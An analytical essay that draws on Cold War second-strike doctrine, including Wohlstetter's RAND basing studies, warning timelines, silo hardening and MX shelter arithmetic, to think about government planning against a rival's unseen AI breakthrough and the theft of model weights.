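# Second-strike doctrine as a model for AI security planning without warning

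## Surprise attack, warning and the AI planning problem

Second-strike doctrine is the part of Cold War nuclear strategy that deals with surviving a surprise attack. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation, and a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing one. During the 1950s some American planners came to doubt that they would get timely warning of a Soviet attack, and they looked for forces that would still work without it. The best-known public statement of the idea came from Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back despite an attack, which matching the attacker's arsenal does not provide.

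Some analysts of advanced artificial intelligence now face a related difficulty, because a government might learn of a rival's decisive advance only when the rival uses it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, says that advances in AI threaten to invalidate the assumptions behind the present US defence architecture. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that Washington should plan for a technology-driven crisis on that assumption.

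### Kinds of warning

Strategic warning is evidence that an attack is likely, received before it begins, while tactical warning comes after the attack has begun but before it lands. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, traces the distinction to Cold War usage, in which intelligence agencies were responsible for strategic warning and the commanders who would fight were responsible for tactical warning.

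The meanings of "strategic" and "tactical" warning have since shifted. Proctor finds that some writers reserve "strategic" for notice of six months to two years and "tactical" for days to weeks. By contrast, an instruction from US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, allows strategic warning to come only minutes before hostilities start, according to text quoted by the Nautilus Institute. The older sense is the useful one for nuclear planning because it depends on whether the attack has started, not on how much notice there is.

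Strategic warning of a nuclear attack can come from signs that an adversary is readying its nuclear forces, such as their dispersal, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. An AI counterpart might be an intercepted order to prepare a cyberattack on a company's data centres. Tactical warning of a nuclear attack can come from an infrared satellite, which in a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group, detects the hot plume of a Russian missile one minute after launch. In the AI case, tactical warning could be an alarm, raised while there is still time to cut the connection, that intruders have entered a laboratory's network and begun copying its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model).

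Technological surprise is a different sort of ignorance, in which a rival's capability becomes known only when the rival uses or shows it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) classes the test as a surprise of timing. Its main AI example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. R1 shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

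R1 did not shock most AI researchers, though. Publications, patents and commercial activity had shown how Chinese work was progressing, but officials did not talk to the people who were reading them. Whether R1 was a true surprise depends on whose knowledge matters. Proctor quotes Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of warning, who held that warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker. By that test, the US government had no warning of R1, even though the evidence was public.

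Langan Riekhof and Lin use a wider definition than the one above. They include any unexpected technological development that upsets core planning assumptions and forces a major response, so asbestos and plastics qualify because of the harm they caused decades later. Planning against a rival requires only the narrower definition, which covers cases where one side has a capability that the other has not noticed.

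### The nuclear timeline

According to *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf, 2021), a long-range missile fired from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine closer to American shores might take half that time.

The first radars built to detect such missiles, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System of the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' warning. A missile would therefore have completed roughly half its flight before anyone in Washington knew of it. In the time left, officers would have had to judge whether the signal was real, officials to reach the president, the president to make a decision, and crews to receive the order and launch.

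Officials disagreed on whether this was feasible. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a July 1960 study by planners at the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and concludes from it that 15 minutes was hardly enough to assess the situation, decide and send the order. Sixteen months later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wrote to assure a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to confer with the president, send the order and launch every bomber on alert, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. Burr is sceptical because the Atlas was a cumbersome liquid-fuelled missile that crews could not fire quickly unless they had already fuelled it.

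Warning satellites, which came into service in the early 1970s, could detect a missile during much of the first half of its flight, which the early radars had missed. Even so, Woolf reports estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Those estimates assume a 30-minute flight. A missile launched from a nearby submarine would arrive in about 15 minutes, and detection and launch procedures alone could use up most of that time.

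Analysts identified the problem well before the missiles existed. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, calculated that the defences then planned for the American bomber force would be entirely ineffective against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade. Four years later, Wohlstetter complained that published analysis still assumed the Soviet Union would attack in ways that suited the defender. In these scenarios, Soviet bombers would fly over the Arctic, straight through the American radar line, and refuel over Canada, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". Defenders in other fields also tend to imagine the attack that would give them the most notice.

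### Four responses, and two ways to deter

A government that fears a nuclear attack, or is under one, has four possible responses.

- Preemption means striking first because the other side is believed to be about to strike or to gain a decisive advantage.
- Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before it lands.
- Ride-out means absorbing the attack before deciding on a response and carrying it out.
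- No response means that retaliation never comes, because nothing usable has survived or because the surviving leaders see no point in it.

Preemption, launch on warning and ride-out differ in the warning they require. Preemption depends on strategic warning, which Burr judged unlikely to be available. Launch on warning depends on tactical warning, which must be correct because nobody can recall a missile in flight. Officials argued for decades over whether to rely on it. Ride-out requires no warning, but it does require forces that can survive an attack. A government without such forces cannot respond if it misses the warning.

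All this preparation was meant to prevent an attack. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, while deterrence by denial does so by making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim. A hidden submarine that could destroy an attacker's cities deters by punishment. A missile silo strong enough to survive a near miss deters in both ways, because it makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed and preserves a missile for retaliation. In AI security, a laboratory practises denial when it makes its model weights very hard to copy, and a government practises punishment when it promises to retaliate against whoever copies them.

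A lack of warning weakens deterrence by punishment more than deterrence by denial. Good defenses work whether or not anyone is watching them, but punishment requires someone to notice the attack, identify the attacker, and still have the means to retaliate.

### A physicist and a secret warhead

Radars and alert bombers were built around weapons planners already knew about. Wohlstetter's essay also describes a very able analyst who was wrong about the weapon itself.

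In 1956 Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning British physicist with wartime experience of military operations research, published *Atomic Weapons and East-West Relations*, which assessed the nuclear balance from public information. He acknowledged that the military might be hiding an invention that completely changed the situation, but decided that it was "fairly safe to disregard this possibility". A few pages later he wrote "This seems unlikely" about a report that Americans had found a way to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. By 1958 it was common knowledge that these missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, and Wohlstetter pointed out that this invalidated Blackett's calculations about missile attacks on bomber bases and removed the basis for much of his optimism.

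Wohlstetter told this story to win an argument. The secret was American, so this was not a case of one government surprising another. Blackett also had the decisive report but did not believe it, which makes him similar to the officials whom DeepSeek surprised. The case is better evidence that experts explain away facts that don't fit their views than that inventions arrive without warning signs.

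It is no safer to expect secret breakthroughs everywhere. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims about new missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost always optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the 2002 American intelligence estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, of which the invading forces found no evidence. Wohlstetter dealt with this uncertainty by relying on conclusions that public information could support, whatever the secrets turned out to be.

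### Why an algorithmic breakthrough could go unseen

An algorithmic breakthrough is a large gain in AI capability from better methods, without matching, visible growth in computing hardware. It would leave less to observe than a missile programme. Missile engineers have to test engines, fly prototypes over long distances and build launch sites, and satellites or radar can record each step. The work is also slow. Wohlstetter described the bomber force of the early 1960s with some confidence because such forces change more slowly than people think.

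A better way of training a model consists of an idea and some code, so a team can try it in an existing data centre, on chips that foreign analysts have already counted. A photograph of the building would look the same before and after it worked. A very large training run still uses a great deal of electricity, from which analysts can infer how much computing is going on but little about what it achieves.

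DeepSeek is partial evidence for this. American export controls had limited Chinese access to the most advanced chips, and Chinese engineers responded with software closely fitted to the hardware they had. Outside observers had assumed that progress required better hardware, and Langan Riekhof and Lin say flatly that they were wrong. The evidence is only partial because researchers in DeepSeek's field were publishing their work as they went, which a state programme that wanted to keep its lead would not do.

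The opposing view is that nobody could hide a change this large for long. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments over whether China would try to stop the United States from building artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. One argument is that a transition lasting months to years, with AI systems taking over more and more of the research, would probably give China the chance to notice and respond. China also has strong intelligence services, and American laboratories are unlikely to keep them out. Delaney concedes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump that catches China unawares, but thinks this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

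Some of this also applies to other rivals. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that private firms and academics will keep making most AI-driven discoveries, and that these will spread quickly, including to America's rivals. If so, a secret lead may not stay secret for long, although a government may also be slow to learn of an advance made by a company in its own country.

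The argument from time is persuasive when the transition is slow and a capable spy service can watch it from inside. It is weaker when Washington is looking at a closed project in China, and a steady past trend can only show that jumps are uncommon. A government could also notice progress without understanding where it leads. Delaney points out that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could follow American work closely and still be surprised by the result. A gradual transition also has no single event comparable to a missile launch. Delaney finds no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to act against, so an analyst could watch the whole transition and never settle on a day to raise the alarm.

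### Whether AI could supply the missing warning

Brenner (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, winter 2025/26) that AI will not eliminate strategic surprise. The data needed to avoid a surprise are often unavailable because the target is hard to spy on, because laws and classification rules prevent information from being combined, or because an adversary's own AI systems have planted false material. Even when the data are good, leaders can misread them or distort them for political ends. Brenner does expect AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts.

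*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) makes the case more briefly, using past failures. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American U-2 spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that Moscow had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to, and it is not clear that more evidence would have helped. Unlike the weather, governments also react to one another's forecasts. Brenner argues that even a machine with humanlike general intelligence would have a point of view and so could be surprised.

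These are human failures, so using them to predict how machines will fail is an inference, and Brenner reports no trial in which an AI system made the Cuban mistake. The broader claim, that no forecaster can be sure of a contingent future, is hard to dispute. Brenner also concedes that AI may lengthen warning by hours or days. That would be an enormous gain against a 30-minute missile flight, but it would do much less for a government that does not know what capability to look for.

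### What each planner is missing

Nuclear planners generally knew enough about the weapon to estimate its speed, accuracy and destructive power, and from these how many bombers might survive an attack. They could not count on learning of the attack in time. Second-strike planning therefore sought to ensure that retaliation did not depend on tactical warning, without giving up warning systems. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 interdependent measures to increase warning, help more aircraft survive and speed recovery.

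AI planners mainly lack warning that a rival has gained a new capability. A rival could hold a decisive advance for weeks without attacking anyone, and sensors would have no launch to detect. An eventual attack might take a form that the defender had never thought to test against. A planner in 1958 could estimate how many bombers would survive a hundred missiles of a given accuracy. Planners cannot make a similar estimate for an AI advance that nobody outside the rival's laboratory has seen, because they have no comparable figures to use.

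## What a second-strike capability requires

Wohlstetter's argument about deterrence followed several years of work on where the US Air Force should keep its bombers. RAND began this work in the summer of 1951 at the request of the Air Staff. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) set out the full results for the force planned for 1956 to 1961.

That force would consist mainly of B-47s, medium bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most B-47s at home in peacetime and, once war began, to send nearly every combat-ready wing to fight from bases overseas. The RAND team compared four arrangements:

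- bombers fight from advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union;
- bombers fight from intermediate overseas bases, farther back;
- bombers fight from the United States, and tanker aircraft refuel them in the air;
- bombers fight from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel on the ground.

For each basing arrangement, the team estimated the cost of destroying the same Soviet industrial targets while Soviet aircraft were bombing the American bases. Bases close to the targets made the bombers cheaper to use but easier to hit on the ground. About five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor, and most would get too little warning for crews to fly their aircraft to safety. Bombers at home were also in danger. A single mass attack, with 120 bombs aimed at the bomber force, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium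 bombers. With adequate warning, the loss would fall below 20 per cent.

Refuelling in the air kept the bombers at home but required a huge tanker fleet. A campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. The intermediate bases did worst of all, because they were nearly as exposed as the advanced bases and still needed expensive long-range flights. If the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs to attacking the advanced bases, they cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. At 120 bombs, they cost as much as air refuelling.

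Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred refuelling on the ground. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory, at irregular times, so an attacker would probably find the base empty. They consistently judged a system by how many bombers would survive to fight, which could reverse an ordinary cost comparison. One package of extra defences for overseas bases added 30 per cent to the cost of each bomber bought, but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent.

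By April 1954 the Air Force was already planning to fly some medium-bomber wings from the United States and stage them through overseas bases. Wohlstetter wrote four years later that the Air Force had recalled many bombers and now used the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. RAND had briefed the Air Staff and several commands, so it can claim some of the credit, but its own team attributed the changes in Air Force plans to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile.

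### When the warning disappears

Refuelling bases protected bombers overseas, but bombers at home still needed time to take off. An intercontinental ballistic missile would arrive before they could. In their 1954 memorandum, Wohlstetter and Hoffman found that better radars near the targets might give three minutes' notice at most. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles, fired together, could destroy more than 80 per cent of the strategic bombers.

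Their remedy was to put the bombers in underground shelters, which would take advantage of the missile's inaccuracy. They assumed that at a range of 5,500 nautical miles, half the missiles would land more than three nautical miles, or about 18,000 feet, from the target. A 500-kiloton warhead could destroy an unsheltered bomber 17,400 feet away, so a missile aimed at one had roughly an even chance of destroying it. An underground shelter would reduce that distance to about 3,600 feet, and a much tougher one to about 600 feet. They expected a salvo of roughly 300 missiles to destroy 30 per cent of the medium bombers in the ordinary shelters and about 2 per cent of those in the tougher ones.

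The 2 per cent figure is for a shelter that nobody had designed, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman did not know what it would cost or whether engineers could build it. Both figures also assume that missiles would stay inaccurate. A Soviet bomber crew that could drop a 25-megaton bomb within about 1,500 feet of its target might destroy 33 of the 65 aircraft on even the toughest base. Wohlstetter and Hoffman therefore recommended preparing separately for an inaccurate attack without warning and an accurate one with warning. They expected the shelters to remain useful against missiles until about the end of the 1960s.

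### The argument of 1958

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* turned these calculations into a general argument, starting from the claim that deterrence depends on what survives an attack. A government thinking of striking first has no reason to fear weapons that it expects to destroy. Peacetime totals can therefore overstate or understate a country's ability to deter. In its 1956 follow-up to the base study, the report that recommended 50 protective measures, RAND pointed out that a smaller and inferior force might still deter if it could survive, while a larger and better one might fail to deter.

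The next premise is that an opponent will choose the attack that suits him. This is why Wohlstetter objected to "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", scenarios in which Soviet bombers flew through the American radar line rather than around it. RAND had found the same flaw in official war games, some played at the highest levels. In these games a Soviet attack generally devastated the United States, yet never prevented a devastating reply. The designers had usually fixed the amount of warning beforehand, so the players on the Soviet side could not look for ways to reduce it. They had often sent the attackers straight at the defences to give the defenders practice, although a real attacker could fly over, under or around them. That may be good training, but it does not test whether a country could retaliate.

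Soviet planners apparently flattered themselves in the same way. Wohlstetter cited reports in *Red Star*, the Soviet military newspaper, of exercises in which generally only the attacking side used atomic weapons.

He also warned against taking comfort from uncertainty. An attacker can watch the defender for months and choose when to strike, so the defender is the more uncertain of the two. On 3 December 1941, a few days before Japan attacked, the British commander in the Far East, Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, told reporters that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

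If both premises hold, matching an opponent's weapons does not by itself deter him. One old atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern jets on the ground. RAND called the goal of matching the Soviet Union plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", although the United States usually reacted to a new Soviet weapon with a crash programme to build something similar.

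Wohlstetter gave no figure for how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and many of his disagreements with other writers stem from this question. If a few surviving bombs would deter any government from attacking, a second-strike capability is much easier to obtain than he thought.

### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a retaliatory force has to clear, and failure at any one of them is enough to stop it. Losses also accumulate. If four-fifths of a force got past each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of it would destroy its targets. Even a good system can handle some hurdles better than others, as was the case with Polaris, the submarine-launched missile the US Navy was then developing.

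1. Peacetime operation must be affordable and reasonably safe for years on end. Many people believed that a third of American bombers were always in the air, ready for combat. In fact the bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. A permanent patrol by a third of the force would have been extremely expensive. Safety can also conflict with protection, because spreading weapons out and moving them around puts more people in control of them and creates more chances for an accident.

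2. The force must survive the attack. Bombers on alert deep inside the American warning network had good prospects against Soviet bombers, worse ones against intercontinental missiles and very poor ones against missiles fired from the sea. Polaris did well here because its submarines were mobile and hidden.

3. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Polaris was in trouble at this point, as were bombers already in the air. An enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that sent the orders, and a submarine that nobody can find may also be hard to reach.

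4. The weapons must get to enemy territory, which for bombers was largely a matter of fuel. Wohlstetter and colleagues had calculated that tankers could extend a B-47's radius from 1,750 to 3,600 nautical miles at three times the cost, and to 5,200 at ten times. Most American bombers would still need some use of overseas bases in the early 1960s. Polaris could do without them, although support ships based overseas would allow the Navy to keep more of its submarines at sea.

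5. The weapons must penetrate active defences such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Designers had kept Polaris small so that it would fit in a submarine, which left less room for decoys and jammers. Numbers also matter here, because a large raid can overwhelm defences that would stop a small one. A country that spends heavily on protecting its weapons can afford fewer of them, and loses more than a proportionate share of its striking power at this stage.

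6. The weapons must destroy their targets despite shelters or evacuation. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons, with an average accuracy of two miles, could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60, and deep rock shelters might push the number above a thousand. Polaris, with its small payload and low accuracy, looked weak against a population protected in this way.

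Wohlstetter concluded that no single system was clearly best, and his list is a good argument for a mixed force whose parts have different weaknesses. His last hurdle is more debatable. To use those shelters, a government would have to build them for millions of people and move everyone inside before attacking. The other side would probably notice, and so get the strategic warning the attacker was trying to deny it.

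### Ten bombs

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would appeal only to "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter thought this view was common and used arithmetic to answer it.

Suppose the ten bombers are at ten separate sites, in shelters that fail only when a missile's crater reaches them, and the attacker has a thousand missiles for each bomber. Wohlstetter put a given bomber's chance of survival at around one in a million, after allowing for missiles that malfunction or miss. Even poor missiles would produce odds this bad. If each had a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, a bomber facing a thousand of them would have slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

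A few bombers might be in the air when the attack came, but at 1956 flying rates a fleet of ten would average less than half an aircraft airborne. Any bomber in the air would then have to get past air defences that were on alert. Rovere had gone from owning ten bombs to delivering ten bombs and left out almost all the steps in between.

Wohlstetter's further claim, that modest civil defences could keep the damage from ten delivered bombs "within tolerable limits", is much weaker because it requires a judgement about what Soviet leaders would tolerate, which cannot be calculated from blast effects. The example is also a deliberate exaggeration by Rovere, with a thousand attacking missiles for every target, so it cannot show that the much larger American force of 1958 was in similar danger.

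### Rockets to answer rockets

Thor and Jupiter were American intermediate-range missiles intended for bases in allied European countries. Wohlstetter called the decision to send them overseas the principal public response to Soviet advances in rocketry. The decision looked like a direct answer to the Soviet missiles, since European bases made up for the shorter range and the allies gained some control over the weapons.

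As a means of retaliation, though, the missiles had nearly every weakness that had led the Air Force to bring its bombers home. The Soviet Union could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield to nearby bases as it could at intercontinental range, and its missiles would be more than twice as accurate at that shorter range. Press reports suggested that the installations would have no bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in them for long, so a launch required a countdown that might be interrupted. Crews could not recall a missile launched on a doubtful warning, as they could a bomber, and two governments might have to agree before anyone fired it.

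Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, argued in 1959 that overseas missiles would still present an attacker with a dilemma. If the Soviet Union destroyed them first, the attack would alert the United States. If it timed all its missiles to land together, those on the longer flight to America would be detected early enough for the overseas bases to fire. Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960), using Smith's example of an attack from Vladivostok.

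A Soviet missile on a low path to the San Francisco area would take 24 minutes, and a radar in Alaska could detect it after 11. To hit Okinawa at the same time as San Francisco, Soviet crews would fire a second missile three minutes after that detection. To prevent that launch, the Americans would have three minutes to interpret the signal, decide, send the order, count down, launch and hit Vladivostok, but their missile's flight alone would take longer than that. Soviet planners could cut the interval to two minutes by firing the first missile from Anadyr, which is closer to the United States. Smith's dilemma therefore did not protect against a well-coordinated attack, even if the United States was willing to fire on a radar signal alone.

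The deployment still had a political purpose. Wohlstetter agreed that the United States urgently needed a visible answer to the Soviet missiles, because its allies feared that it would no longer risk Soviet retaliation to defend them. He also thought overseas bases were valuable in limited wars. But he objected to counting the missiles as retaliatory power when a surprise attack would probably destroy them. Missiles that were dangerous but easy to destroy might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first.

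### The missile gap

Wohlstetter had warned that at critical points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the country was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles (the "missile gap"). In September 1961 American intelligence agencies, by then using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the United States was ahead.

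The attack that Wohlstetter and Hoffman had calculated required about 150 missiles fired at once, which the Soviet Union could not have managed in 1961. This is a serious criticism of the more alarming parts of Wohlstetter's case. He knew how often American missiles had fallen short of early claims, and Soviet engineers were likely to have similar trouble. RAND said in 1956 that it had used low-to-reasonable estimates of Soviet strength, and that intelligence had tended to understate Soviet progress on nuclear weapons and ways to deliver them. For long-range missiles, however, the estimates were too high.

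Critics also thought that Wohlstetter exaggerated Soviet willingness to attack. The former diplomat George Kennan called the American concern with surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He argued that its leaders might see a first strike as the smaller risk if they faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere or expected to be attacked. The wartime losses are poor evidence that Soviet leaders would be willing to attack, since Germany invaded the Soviet Union and its leaders had not chosen to accept such losses.

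RAND's better example was Pearl Harbor. In November 1941, American officers decided that the hazards were too great for Japan to attack. Japanese planners had spent months debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 in their favour or against, and they went ahead although most thought the odds were against them. The example shows that a government may accept a gamble its opponent considers foolish, but not that Soviet leaders were inclined to take one with nuclear weapons.

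The best reply to the criticism is that the Air Force had to choose its posture before anyone knew the facts. RAND began its base study in 1951 for a force that would serve from 1956 to 1961, and the satellite photographs came at the end of that period. The recommended protection was also relatively cheap. RAND estimated that its 1956 programme would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence, and wanted less than $60 million of that committed immediately, for the items that would take longest to prepare.

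Albert Wohlstetter did not think that uncertainty justified every precaution. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of work by him and his wife Roberta, quotes his 1963 advice to be sceptical of sweeping predictions that come with a demand for urgent and sweeping action. He was thinking of preventive war and total disarmament. His critics could fairly have applied the same advice to his darker forecasts of 1958, though spending 5 per cent on protection is hardly sweeping action.

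Wohlstetter's recommendations varied in how much they depended on the forecast of Soviet strength. He and his colleagues admitted that they could not reliably predict Soviet capabilities in 1956, but ground refuelling was the cheapest arrangement at both levels of attack they compared. They allowed that fighting from overseas bases might look better if Soviet strength proved much lower than expected. The case for missile shelters depended more directly on the threat. Wohlstetter and Hoffman claimed that protecting the bombers would cost much less than leaving them exposed, "provided the threat is a real one".

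## How forces survive an attack, and the arithmetic of survival

The shelters that Wohlstetter and Hoffman proposed in 1954 would have worked only while Soviet missiles stayed inaccurate. By the late 1970s accuracy had improved enough that Congress and the Defense Department wanted something safer than a concrete silo for the next American long-range missile, the ten-warhead MX. Congress asked its technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study the question. *MX Missile Basing* (OTA, 1981) examined eleven ways of basing the missile and judged five feasible. These options relied on hardening, dispersal, mobility, concealment and active defence, and OTA also considered how each would add to the diversity of American forces. An attacker can counter each of these methods, but doing so takes resources.

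### Hardening

Like the bomber shelters of 1954, a silo works by reducing the lethal radius (LR), the distance within which an explosion destroys the missile inside. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), which Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, defines as the radius of the circle that contains half the firing errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is:

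1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius (LR) equals the CEP, the shelter has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. OTA's example is a one-megaton warhead and a shelter that can withstand 600 pounds per square inch. The blast reaches that pressure 1,800 feet away, so a missile with a CEP of 1,800 feet destroys the shelter half the time. Halving the CEP to 900 feet raises LR/CEP to 2 and its square to 4. The shelter's chance of surviving falls to 0.5⁴, or one in 16, and the kill probability rises to about 94 per cent.

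Better accuracy undid the protection that hardening gave silos. To restore even odds of survival, the defender would have to halve the lethal radius, which means making the silo about eight times as strong, because blast pressure near an explosion falls off roughly with the cube of distance. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, expected that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90 per cent of America's 1,054 land-based missiles. Against missiles that accurate, a silo's best chance of surviving is that the warhead aimed at it malfunctions. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, applies similar calculations to non-nuclear weapons that penetrate the earth before exploding.

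The formula gives only an estimate, because nobody knows an untested attack's CEP or lethal radius precisely. *Probability distributions for weapon system effectiveness*, a Lawrence Livermore laboratory report, treats both as random variables, so the result is a range of probabilities. Small errors make a large difference to the number of survivors. Suppose an attacker expects a 94 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 silos, but its CEP is 20 per cent larger than it thinks. The true chance is about 85 per cent, and roughly 146 missiles survive instead of 63.

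### Dispersal and cost exchange

Dispersal spreads a force over more targets, far enough apart that one explosion cannot destroy two of them. The columnist Joseph Alsop took comfort in his belief that there were at least 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries, all of which the Soviet Union would have to hit within a very short time. Wohlstetter replied that the true number was less than a tenth of that, and that a great power could fire a thousand missiles or more. He also thought putting oceans between the bases added very little, since they only had to be farther apart than the reach of a bomb.

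An attacker answers dispersal by buying more weapons, so the outcome depends on relative cost. The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends on added protection with what an attacker spends to cancel it. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet intercontinental missile that could destroy it on the ground might cost sixteen million. The squadron therefore cost as much as about 31 missiles. After allowing for missiles that would fail or miss, he put the ratio at "some ten for one or better", which implies about three missiles for each squadron.

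Strictly speaking, this compares the value of a target with the cost of destroying it. A government considering dispersal must compare the cost of one more base with the cost of one more enemy weapon. Wohlstetter thought the weapon was much cheaper. He considered some dispersal essential but didn't think it should be the main defence.

Missiles with several warheads made the problem worse, because each missile in a silo became a more valuable target and each attacking missile could hit more silos. According to OTA, an attacker would need at most two warheads to destroy an MX missile and its ten warheads in an undefended silo.

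### One missile for every 23 shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a scheme that would reverse this advantage. The Air Force would hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart, with decoys in the other 22. A large truck would shuffle the missile and the decoys around the cluster. Each shelter had to withstand a hit on the shelter next door, but not a direct hit. If the Soviet Union did not know which shelter held the missile, it would have to attack all 23.

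OTA estimated that by 1990 the Soviet Union could aim as many as 7,000 warheads at the MX, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target. It calculated that the United States would need about 8,250 shelters to withstand this attack. With one missile for every 23 shelters, that means 359 missiles. The warheads would destroy 5,950 shelters and leave 2,300. One in 23 of those would hold a missile, so about 100 missiles would survive.

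The planned 4,600 shelters would do far worse, because the attacker would have enough warheads to hit many of them twice. If it spread the 7,000 warheads evenly, 2,400 shelters would receive two each and 2,200 would receive one. Of the shelters hit once, 15 per cent would survive, which is 330. Of those hit twice, 15 per cent of 15 per cent would survive, which is 54. That leaves 384 shelters and about 17 of the 200 missiles. The Air Force had planned for a threat of roughly 3,000 warheads because it assumed arms control would limit the Soviet force. About 89 missiles would survive an attack of that size.

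The figure of 17 assumes that the two hits are independent, so the first warhead's failure does not affect the second. *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) notes that calculations of how well missile defences work depend on the same condition. Real warheads may not be independent, because the explosion of the first can destroy or disturb the second (an effect called fratricide), and a shared guidance error could make both miss in the same direction. If the second warhead never destroyed a shelter that the first had missed, 690 shelters and 30 missiles would survive. The average for 8,250 shelters does not depend on this assumption, because no shelter in that case receives two warheads.

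Shelters also changed the cost of adding warheads relative to the cost of protecting missiles from them. By OTA's estimates, in 1980 dollars, a system that could keep about 100 missiles safe from 7,000 warheads would cost $62.4 billion to buy and run until 2000. Against 12,000 warheads it would cost $82.6 billion, so offsetting each additional Soviet warhead would cost the United States about $4 million. Soule and Davison studied a cheaper design, with vertical shelters, intended to let 1,000 American warheads survive. They estimated that it would cost $35 billion against 5,928 Soviet warheads and $63 billion against 23,000, or about $1.6 million for each extra warhead, although many of the extra ones were smaller.

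The Soviet Union might have added warheads cheaply by fractionation, replacing the warheads on a large missile with a greater number of smaller ones. OTA warned that it might also accept an unfavorable exchange ratio. A government with warheads to spare could use many of them to eliminate America's entire land-based missile force.

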